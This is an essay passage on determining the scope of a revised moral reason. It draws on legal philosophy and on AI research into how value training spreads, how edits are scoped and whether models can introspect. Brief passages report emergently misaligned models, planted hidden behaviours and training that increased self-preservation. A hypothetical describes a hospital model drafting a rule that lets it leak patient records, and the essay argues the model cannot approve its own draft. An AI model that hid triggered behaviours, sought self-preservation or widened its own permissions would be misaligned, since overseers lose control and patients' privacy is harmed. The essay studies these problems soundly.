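2. If a decision about the listener's own life depends on the matter, the listener can't make that decision on true information.
3. If the listener has not agreed to this, the speaker overrides the listener's authority over their own life.
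4. Something counts against any act that does so.

Her example is a retired teacher with a heart condition. One wet Tuesday she told him that a treatment nearly always works. It works about a third of the time, he believed her, he had to choose between this treatment and another, and he had not agreed to let her mislead him. From these facts and the four rules she can prove that something counted against what she said. Working backwards from rule 4, she keeps these conditions:

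- the speaker says something false
- the listener believes it
- a decision about the listener's own life depends on it
- the listener has not agreed to it.

The conditions leave out the weather, the man's profession, his heart condition and even medicine. They cover the investor who trusts the broker and the buyer who trusts the car dealer, but not poker players, who have agreed to bluffing, or professional traders who don't believe the broker's sales talk.

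These conditions don't cover everything her theory might condemn. The broker's misleading chart contains no false figure, so rule 1 doesn't apply to it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the method gives only sufficient conditions, because it covers only cases to which the same explanation applies. If the adviser also believes that a selection of true figures can create a false picture, she can add that as a rule, use it to explain the chart, and get a second set of conditions. An observer with only the first set might wrongly conclude that she went too far in objecting to the chart.

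A mistake in the theory is more serious. The adviser can change her theory in any of the following ways and still prove the verdict about the retired teacher:

| Change to the theory | Effect on the reach |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 no longer requires the listener to believe the falsehood | It wrongly includes sales talk that the traders ignore |
| Rule 2 applies only to medical decisions | It wrongly leaves out investors and car buyers |
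| Rule 3 no longer mentions agreement | It wrongly includes the cheerful answer and the bluff at poker |

The original example can't reveal any of these mistakes, so she has to test the theory on other cases she is already confident about, including some where she thinks the falsehood is acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three kinds of imperfect theory. An incomplete theory can't explain the example, an intractable one would take too long to use, and an inconsistent one gives conflicting answers. Their stacking theory is inconsistent because it gives every end table a weight of 5 but also allows a different weight to be calculated from the table's volume and density. Their list omits theories that are consistent but false. These are probably the greatest danger in ethics, because we can't check a moral theory by measurement as we can a table's weight.

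Explanation-based generalization is better for finding where a reason applies, and Horty's model is better for recording which reasons outweigh others. The patient's request therefore belongs among the adviser's conditions, not in her ranking. All four conditions hold for the man who asks after the crash whether his wife survived, so there is a reason not to tell him that she survived. The adviser can then add to her ranking that saving a listener's life matters more than his need for the truth.

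Precedents can stand in for part of a theory. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program called ANALOGY that learned to recognise cups from stored examples, such as a brick whose flat bottom made it stable. The program assumed that a flat bottom would make other things stable too. An adviser who relies only on her past judgments makes the same kind of assumption when she moves from advising patients to advising investors. She can defend it only by explaining why the need for the truth mattered.

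### More and less general descriptions of a reason

When the adviser changed her mind, she stopped telling falsehoods about how well treatments work. The same change also fits three successively broader descriptions: she stopped telling falsehoods about medical matters, about matters that people's decisions depend on, and, at least in that consultation, about anything at all.

American constitutional lawyers argue about the same difficulty, because courts give special protection to some "fundamental" rights that the Constitution doesn't list. In *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, Tribe and Dorf (1990) ask how a court should decide whether a particular liberty is one of them. The more abstractly the court describes the rights it already protects, the more easily a new claim will fit. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court asked whether there was a fundamental right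 to engage in homosexual sodomy, and said no. The dissenting judges thought the case was about the right to be let alone. When the Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003, it said it had failed to appreciate the extent of the liberty at stake. In a 1997 opinion quoted in *Finding Rights Specifically*, Justice David Souter accepted that the outcome may depend on how broadly a judge states the competing principles.

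Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that judges look for the most specific tradition that protects or denies the right in question. Tribe and Dorf object that the judge's own values would still affect the choice, because a description can be specific in more than one way. For example, "falsehoods told to heart patients" and "falsehoods told to retired teachers" are both narrower than "falsehoods told to patients", but neither is narrower than the other.

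The adviser's best reply is that her explanation determines the level of description. She can leave out medicine because her proof works without it, but not the listener's decision, because the proof depends on it. This is less arbitrary than choosing the broadest or narrowest description that fits.

A critic can answer that the adviser chose the explanation. Another adviser, whose basis is trust in doctors, would use the same method and get a reason that applies only in medicine. But the two advisers can at least argue about which basis is better. Each should write down the basis of her reason along with its reach, so that she can't quietly switch to a more convenient basis once she sees where the first one leads.

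### Endless rules that fit the same cases

A second difficulty remains even if everyone agrees on the level. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman defined a new colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but anyone who expects emeralds first examined from that date on to be grue expects them to be blue, not green.

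The same trick works with moral judgments. Everything the adviser has said so far fits both the rule that deceiving people who need the truth is wrong and the rule that such deception is wrong until 2030 and harmless afterwards.

She may protest that she never meant anything about 2030. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt even on this. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

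x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both functions. She can't refute the sceptic by quoting the rule she learned for addition, because he can reinterpret the words of that rule too. He could reinterpret any statement of reach the adviser wrote in the same way.

Goodman himself thought that we are entitled to use "green" for prediction because people have long used it successfully, whereas nobody has successfully predicted things using "grue". David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for what our words mean. Rigoni finds replies such as Lewis's more convincing than the sceptical view. The adviser can add that her explanation gives the date no role because it has no bearing on anyone's authority over their own life.

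A determined sceptic could still object that "authority" can be reinterpreted too. But that objection applies equally to recipes, traffic laws and arithmetic. If we can rely on those, it gives us no special reason to distrust a statement about the reach of a reason.

Part of the puzzle is a practical problem for language models. Nobody is tempted by the 2030 rule, because people find much the same rules natural, but a neural network may find different ones natural. For example, some emergently misaligned models seem normal until a prompt resembles their training data, a rule few people would have guessed. A model could agree with a written principle in a hundred ordinary cases and still follow a rule of this kind, so the developer should think of the most likely alternatives and include cases where they give different answers.

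On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we count someone as following a rule as long as their answers agree with those of the people around them. Many philosophers reject this as an account of meaning. It is more plausible as practical advice, since someone who has unknowingly started following a deviant rule can't discover this by checking what seems obvious to them.

### The influence of one vivid case

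The adviser may also misjudge what other cases are like. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that having a real dispute in front of them can mislead judges when they make law, although this way of making law is often praised. To make a good rule, a judge has to imagine the whole range of cases it will apply to, but she will tend to treat the one in her courtroom, with real people who want an answer, as typical. Schauer compares her to someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane and overestimates the chance of another.

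In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin summarises Schauer's argument that people tend to settle when the law is clear and go to trial when it isn't. A judge therefore sees an unusual selection of cases, and may change a rule that works well in the many cases she never sees.

Suppose the adviser changed her mind because of one patient, an engineer who wanted every figure and was furious to learn that she had misled him. She might conclude that everyone needs the figures and write a reason that would require her to recite survival rates even to people who would rather have a plain recommendation. An AI company that writes a new principle after one widely reported failure runs a similar risk.

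Sherwin accepts much of this but thinks judges have a partial remedy. A judge who has to look for precedents will find at least one other set of facts to which the rule applied, and a judge who looks for analogies will find more. Sherwin values this search but is otherwise sceptical of analogies. For example, a court might award a cave to the owner of the land above it because landowners also own the minerals under their land. If that is reasoning at all, the court must be relying on a rule about everything underground, not on a likeness between caves and minerals. Schauer and Sherwin both advise judges to decide early cases narrowly. Sherwin would also have them treat a rule as tentative until it has worked in a significant number of cases.

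Neither has measured how often vivid cases distort rules or how much it helps to search for other cases, and Sherwin says the essay offers no data. The search will probably help the adviser less than it helps a court, because nearly all the cases she remembers are medical, while law reports contain disputes of every kind. She would do better to ask a broker, a car dealer and several very different patients for examples before she writes anything down.

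Someone can start narrowly and still accept that a reason commits her to every case it covers, as long as she distinguishes the cases the reason covers from the cases she has checked. The reason may cover a very wide range from the start, even if she has checked only a small part of it. She can record which cases she has examined and which she has only inferred.

### Consequences that nobody foresaw

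A careful list of the cases a reason covers can still do harm if people treat it as final. In 1706, the English writer Mary Astell asked how all women could be born slaves if all men are born free. Few of the men who had argued against the arbitrary power of kings had meant to question the power of husbands. If they had listed the cases their reason covered, they would have left out marriage, and a later reader who relied on the list would have mistaken a moral discovery for drift.

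The adviser can avoid some of this danger by writing down conditions instead of a list. Mitchell and colleagues draw a comparison with chess. Anyone who knows the rules knows, in principle, everything about the game, because even the best strategy follows from them, yet players still make discoveries. Similarly, the adviser's four conditions already apply to falsehoods about products not yet invented.

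Other new cases don't follow from what she has written. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future don't know what will happen and haven't fully decided what they want. In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The people who made the rule had never considered how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure. They have to decide that now, because they can't find the answer in the rule.

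The adviser will meet similar cases. A patient may have asked for cheerful answers ten years ago and forgotten that she did. Does she still agree to them? The conditions mention agreement without specifying how long it lasts. A good statement of reach should admit such gaps, and might look like this:

- **Reason:** people need true information to decide about their own lives.
- **Basis:** a person has authority over their own life.
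- **Conditions:** the speaker says something false, the listener believes it, a decision about the listener's own life depends on it, and the listener hasn't agreed to it.
- **Covered:** patients, investors and car buyers who rely on what they hear.
- **Not covered:** novels, poker, and patients who have asked for cheerful answers.
- **Undecided:** requests that a patient made under sedation or has since forgotten.
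- **New cases:** anyone who wants to extend the reason must show how the extension follows from the basis.

The last line separates discoveries from other changes. When the adviser adds the misleading chart, she can show that it overrides the investor's authority just as a lie would. Adding novels would require a different basis, such as a dislike of falsehood for its own sake. That would be another value revision, which she should defend separately. The distinction won't always be sharp, because a clever person can often argue from a broad basis to the conclusion she wants. An observer who later scores her actual change should exclude the undecided cases, since no answer to them was right or wrong in advance.

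### Who should approve the reach

The person who knows a reason best may also have the most to gain from misdescribing it. For example, if the adviser's brother is a broker, she has a motive to write "patients" when the correct word is "people", so that the reason doesn't cover his clients.

The problem is greater for an AI system that helps to revise its own values. Suppose a hospital's AI model proposes to adopt the adviser's reason and drafts the statement of that reason's reach. The draft covers false reassurance, as everyone expected, and also errors in patients' bills. It permits the model to send records to a newspaper if the hospital conceals those errors. Covering billing errors seems to be a sound consequence that nobody had noticed, but a reason against deceiving patients isn't automatically a reason to publish their records. If the model could approve its own draft, it could add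 permission for any action, and the statement would no longer restrain it.

Caputo sees a general form of this danger in both judges and AI systems. People have to give them some power to interpret rules, and that power also lets them act against the public's wishes. A sensible response is to let the model propose the reach but not approve it. The model may notice consequences that its developers have missed, so its proposals are worth considering. But someone else should approve the statement before the change, preferably someone who gains nothing from it. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it would probably make the same mistakes.

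The people the change will affect should also have a say. Patients, for example, know better than engineers when a person would rather not hear a prognosis.

The adviser's own case is different because her hospital can decide what she tells its patients but has no right to approve or reject her opinion of poker. Ammann's emphasis on self-determination supports this, since a person who needed permission for every implication of her values would have little control over how they change. Nobody has yet shown that an AI model has a comparable claim to self-determination, and a model that runs in thousands of conversations at once can spread a mistake much faster than she can.

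Approvers can be biased too. The hospital might reject the extension to billing errors because it would cost money. It should have to give a reason for refusing, and that reason should face the same test for ad hoc exceptions as the adviser's. If the hospital claims that patients don't need accurate bills, someone can ask whether it would accept inaccurate bills from its suppliers. Horty's picture of the common law suggests letting many people contribute as a further safeguard. Each court adds to the ranking of reasons, later courts have to respect what it added, and no single judge writes the whole. But some courts can overrule others, so the question of who has the last word remains.

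While the model waits for the hospital's answer, it can report that its reason seems to cover billing errors and keep acting on the approved statement. It should not lie about a bill if a patient asks, because the approved conditions already cover that. If the model is right, the delay could still lead some patients to pay money they don't owe. The hospital could limit this by setting a deadline for its answer and letting the model take an unanswered proposal to an outside reviewer.

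## How to check the actual spread against the stated reach

Once the hospital has approved a statement of how far the adviser's reason reaches, someone can check whether a change of values went that far and no further. The procedure below combines the earlier arguments about reasons, disablers and outweighing. Researchers who edit facts in language models use tests that resemble parts of it, but it is not an established standard. It works for both the adviser and an AI model that a developer is about to train on her reason.

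### The procedure

1. Write down the reason, its basis and its known disablers.
2. Collect cases, and ask several people to sort them independently into covered, not covered and disputed.
3. Ask the agent for its verdict on every case, and then ask again on another occasion.
4. Make the change without using any of the test cases.
5. Ask for the verdicts again, in the same words, and compare them with the old ones.

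The sorting has to come before the change, for the same reason that the statement of reach does.

Each verdict should state whether the act is acceptable overall and whether anything counts against it. If the observer recorded only the first, cases like the injured man's would look like failures to change.

In some covered cases, the old verdict already agrees with the reason. If the adviser has always condemned the car dealer, for example, her new reason doesn't require a different verdict. These cases belong in a separate group, where verdicts should stay the same. Only covered cases where the old verdict conflicts with the reason count toward the score.

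The repeated questions in step 3 show how much the agent's answers to the same question vary, as people's did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. An observer could easily mistake this variation for a small change of values.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two fractions summarise the comparison:

hit rate = covered cases that changed as predicted / all covered cases

false-alarm rate = uncovered cases that changed / all uncovered cases

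Suppose the observer has 40 cases of each kind and tests three agents. The numbers are invented:

| Change | Covered cases that changed | Uncovered cases that changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 36 | 2 | 90% | 5% | 38 |
| Shallow | 8 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 8 |
| Drift | 38 | 30 | 95% | 75% | 68 |

An engineer who counted only the changed cases, and wanted as few as possible, would choose the shallow change, which has 8, over the sound one, which has 38. An engineer who looked only at the hit rate would choose drift. Subtracting one of the two rates from the other is also a mistake. The sound change then scores 85 points, but the shallow change and drift both score 20, although they have opposite faults and need different remedies.

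How to weigh the two kinds of error depends on what they cost. Let m be the cost of a miss, which is a covered case that should have changed and didn't, and f the cost of a false alarm:

total cost = (misses × m) + (false alarms × f)

Let m be the weight of a miss and f the weight of a false alarm. The sound change has 4 misses and 2 false alarms, for a total error of 4m + 2f. The shallow change has 32 misses, for a total of 32m. The shallow change is therefore better only if a false alarm is more than 14 times as bad as a miss. The small-footprint view amounts to setting m to zero, so that a model is not penalized for continuing to help the broker.

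Outside the test, uncovered cases may be far more common than covered ones, so the developer should weight the false-alarm and miss rates by how often each kind of case arises. If uncovered cases outnumber covered ones 100 to 1, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate produce 50 false alarms for every miss. But the everyday false-alarm rate will probably be lower than in the test, because a good test contains unusually difficult uncovered cases.

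Forty cases also leave a lot of uncertainty. If they were a random sample, 36 hits would be compatible with a true hit rate from about 77% to 96%. Even no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

### Choosing cases that can reveal a fault

If the test contained no uncovered cases, drift would score best of the three. Some real tests of knowledge editing have this weakness. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) studied editing systems that store corrections outside the model and must decide whether one applies to a given question. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three standard datasets. Always choosing the best action did no better than following a single fixed rule, because the datasets always asked for the corrected answer and ignoring the correction was never the only right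 choice. Singh then withheld the relevant correction for half of a sample, so that applying no correction was sometimes right, and always choosing the best action scored about 4 percentage points higher than a fixed rule.

The uncovered cases also have to be difficult enough. An adviser who has come to dislike all falsehoods won't change her mind about train timetables, so 40 questions about timetables would give her a false-alarm rate of zero. Novels, bluffs and cheerful answers that a patient has asked for are better tests because they resemble the covered cases. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) makes the same distinction for edited facts. Its hard out-of-scope questions are close in meaning to the edit, and its hard in-scope questions include some whose answers must be deduced from the edit.

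Covered cases can also be too easy. If all 40 were about patients, the shallow change might score 100%, so the observer should include cases from several fields and report the hit rate for each. In the table, the shallow change's eight hits might be the only eight medical cases, which would suggest a habit the adviser learned at work.

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) apply a test of this general kind to moral judgments. They edit a model so that, for example, it describes cheating on an exam as showing "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They then check whether the model gives the new judgment and whether its other judgments have stayed the same. Their main experiments used GPT2-XL, a small, old model. The edits also come without reasons, so we can't tell which other judgments ought to change.

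A developer also needs to compare the model with a copy trained on neutral material, because almost any training changes a model a little. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models on 24 traits, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. They also trained copies on similar material designed to encourage no particular trait, and these copies changed too. For Qwen3.5-9B, the changes were about half as large as the typical side effect of training on a trait, and included refusing somewhat fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Across all its training runs, this model tended to move back toward the version that existed before its developer turned it into an assistant, probably because further training of any kind undoes some of that work.

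The developer should therefore train a second copy on the same amount of neutral material and give it the same test. If that copy also changes its verdict on 2 of the 40 uncovered cases, the two false alarms in the sound row are not evidence that the new reason has spread too far.

### Disputed cases

Some cases are disputed, either because the statement of reach leaves them open, as with the patient who has forgotten that she asked for cheerful answers, or because the people sorting them disagree. The observer should leave these cases out of the two rates but still ask about them and report the results separately.

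The observer can also work out how much the disputed cases could affect the result. Suppose there are ten, and the agent with the sound change altered its verdict on six. On the worst assumption, those six were uncovered and the other four covered, so the hit rate would be 36 out of 44, or 82%, and the false-alarm rate 8 out of 46, or 17%. On the best assumption, the rates would be 91% and 5%. The change looks reasonably good either way. But if there were 60 disputed cases and the agent changed its verdict on half of them, the rates on the worst assumption would be 51% and 46%. The test would then show very little, and the hospital would need to state the reason more precisely before testing anyone.

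An agent may also have a good argument that one of its false alarms was correct. The adviser would have one if the sorters had placed the broker's misleading chart among the uncovered cases. The sorters should then keep the original score, record her argument beside it, and correct the list for the next test, which should use new cases. If they changed the score instead, an agent that argues well could get every false alarm counted as correct.

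Even a perfect score doesn't show that the principle itself is a good one.

### Predicting where a change will spread

A developer would also like to know before training where side effects are likely to appear. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting this. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and trained models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They left out the other 17 because public datasets contained too few suitable examples. They used four models and two training methods, one based on example answers and the other on preferences between pairs of answers.

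To measure the effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. An AI judge scored how well the model's action fitted each value. Let a be a model's average score on value v₂ before training, and a′ its score after training on value v₁. The generalization score is:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if a′ is at least as large as a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a, if a′ is smaller than a

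G is the share of the possible rise or fall in a model's score that happened. If a model scores 0.6 on tact before training on honesty and 0.8 afterwards, it has made half of the possible improvement, so G is 0.5. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5. A G of −1 means the model no longer acts on the value at all.

The side effects on other values were substantial. In one experiment with Qwen-3-8B, G averaged 0.33 for the value the model was training on and 0.18 in magnitude for the others.

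Liu and colleagues then checked whether similar values affect each other more. Similarity between written descriptions hardly predicted G (a rank correlation of 0.05), and similarity between internal activations predicted it moderately at best (0.45). No similarity measure could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. The researchers estimate that this limits the correlation to about 0.89, so even the best method leaves much of the predictable pattern unexplained.

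The text-comparison software doesn't seem to fully explain the poor result for descriptions, since similar software did much better when Liu and colleagues gave it answers that followed or violated each value. A short description apparently leaves out much of what a model learns from examples, so a developer who tries to guess from a list of values which ones will change together should not expect to do well.

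Descriptions of values also leave out the reasons for them. For example, the 66 values include giving clear answers to settled factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty when information may be out of date. Both could rest on a person's need for accurate information, even though they sound like opposites. None of the five methods that Liu and colleagues compared used reasons of this kind. Researchers could ask people to judge, for each pair of values, whether the usual reason for the first also supports the second, and then compare those judgments with G. A high correlation would be some evidence that changes in models tend to spread to values supported by the same reason.

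Even if we could predict G perfectly, we would only know how training spreads, not how it should. A developer who correctly predicts that training for warmth will make a model agree with more false beliefs has learned something useful, but the prediction doesn't justify the agreement. If a model learns to be honest with patients but not with investors, the change is too narrow even if a method predicted it correctly. G is also an average over scenarios that nobody has sorted into covered and uncovered, so a model that changed on 36 covered cases and 2 uncovered ones could have the same G as a model that changed on 19 of each.

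A change of values may spread for causes that have nothing to do with reasons. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examines how language models represent moral, economic and grammatical goodness, and finds that some models mix them up. The researchers suspect, but have not yet tested, that emergent misalignment happens because models represent different kinds of value close together, so training that reverses one also alters the others. If they are right, this closeness would predict spread well but would be a poor guide to whether the spread made sense.

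Hunter and colleagues found a similar mixture of side effects. Training models to claim that they are sentient made them more inclined to preserve themselves. That connection is at least intelligible, since a being with experiences might have a reason to want to keep having them. Training models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. It is hard to think of a reason for cooperation that would also favour punishing people.

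These researchers compared several predictors too, using rank correlations with the side effects of training on example answers:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, at best | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

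Models resemble one another more closely than any theory of their values can yet explain. Liu and colleagues also found this, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the patterns in their different experiments. A developer could therefore try a change on a cheaper model first, see where it spreads, and compare the result with the approved reach. The developer should add more test cases wherever the two differ.

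### Coherent sets of values

Developers usually train a model on many values at once. Liu and colleagues suspected that a model would hold on to a set of values more firmly if the values were similar to one another. They trained a copy of Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets of six values, and defined the *coherence* of a set as the average similarity of its values inside the model. To test robustness, they inserted an answer that violated one of the model's values into a conversation, as if the model had given it. The user then asked to hear more, and a robust model would return to its values instead of continuing the inserted answer.

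Models with more coherent sets were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Two other measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. Coherence based on written descriptions was not significantly related to robustness.

This robustness may arise because values that share a reason support each other under pressure, or because the model may have learned much the same lesson six times from six similar values. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing sets of values that are equally similar inside the model, when only some of the sets share a reason.

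The result also doesn't justify choosing values because they are similar. Honesty and compassion can conflict, and the adviser needs both when she talks to a frightened patient. A developer who dropped one to make the set more coherent might get a more robust model with worse values.

### Whether the stated reason is the operative one

The test depends on having the right reason. Suppose the adviser scores 8 hits out of 40, all involving patients who could sue her. Her hit rate is 20% for the reason she gives, but 100% for "avoid lawsuits", which covers only those eight cases. An observer who suspects another motive should also write down that motive's reach before the change.

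Asking the agent why it changed would be simpler. Several 2026 studies suggest that a language model's answer may be informative, but that researchers usually have to train the model to explain itself first.

A model can follow a rule without being able to state it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after training on example recipes, and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The trained model could still predict its own choices fairly well. When asked what it would put in a dish, it was right about 88% of the time for each ingredient, compared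 with 77% for a guess based on how often it avoided that ingredient.

The avoidance also spread too far. Before training, the model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients in 93% of its answers about what a professional chef would use. This fell to 36% after training on example recipes and 14% after reinforcement learning. The rule covered only the model's own recipes, so it gave the model no reason to misdescribe what chefs do. However, Agarwal's training didn't include a reason for the rule, and a model that had learned why it should avoid butter might have been better at stating the rule and limiting it.

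*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct way to find an operative reason, which is to remove one piece of information from a question and see whether the model's answer changes. In one experiment, the question includes a hint such as "A". If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the hint influenced the answer. The researchers then ask the model to predict what would happen without the hint. Models without special training were right only 14 to 18% of the time.

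Guo and colleagues trained models on correct explanations of how the models had behaved before the training. The training slightly changed the models' behaviour, so some of those explanations were out of date by the end. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models described their new behaviour 63 to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Their explanations also continued to track their behaviour when the researchers added other training, including examples of warm conversation that make models more sycophantic. The method worked only when the researchers kept the model's behaviour from changing too much during training, and they tested one narrow task at a time.

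The same method could test the adviser's reason in a model. The hospital could describe two versions of the broker's sales talk to the model, one given to an investor who is about to buy the fund and one given to someone who is curious but can't buy it. If the model objects equally to both, its objection probably doesn't depend on the listener's decision. The hospital could also keep the decision in the scenario but remove any possibility of a lawsuit. If the objection then disappears, the model's stated concern for people's authority over their own lives doesn't explain it.

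Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training made models better at predicting their own behaviour but also changed that behaviour. A developer should therefore collect the verdicts again after any training in self-explanation, and compare the explanations with the new verdicts.

Other researchers use an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested theirs on seven behaviours that researchers had planted, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. It detected all seven. An earlier kind of adapter missed some completely and described behaviours that weren't there.

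Unintended changes are harder to detect, and they are the most important ones for a test of spread to find. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published and asked each one whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. Without an adapter, the models were right 13 to 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers. With the researchers' adapter, models not used to train it were right 73% of the time in one family and 61% in the other, compared with 65% and 54% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. In areas that were also new to the adapter, its advantage was 8 points for one family and about 1 point for the other. A simple classifier that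 read the models' activations did about as well as the adapter overall, though it couldn't write a report.

Even a model's accurate report about itself may not come from looking inward. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may have been responding only to the question. The paper also describes a study that is harder to explain this way. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by random amounts, and the models could report those amounts accurately, though nobody could guess them from the question. But the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training without being able to observe their own decisions as they make them.

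For the hospital, the source of the model's explanation matters less than whether it predicts the model's verdicts in new cases. But an explanation that comes from guessing what a sensible model would say is likely to fail when the real reason is surprising. The hospital should therefore use the explanation to write new cases, including some in which a rival motive would lead to a different verdict. If the explanation is concern for people's decisions, but the model objects only when someone could sue, the hospital should rely on the verdicts rather than the explanation.
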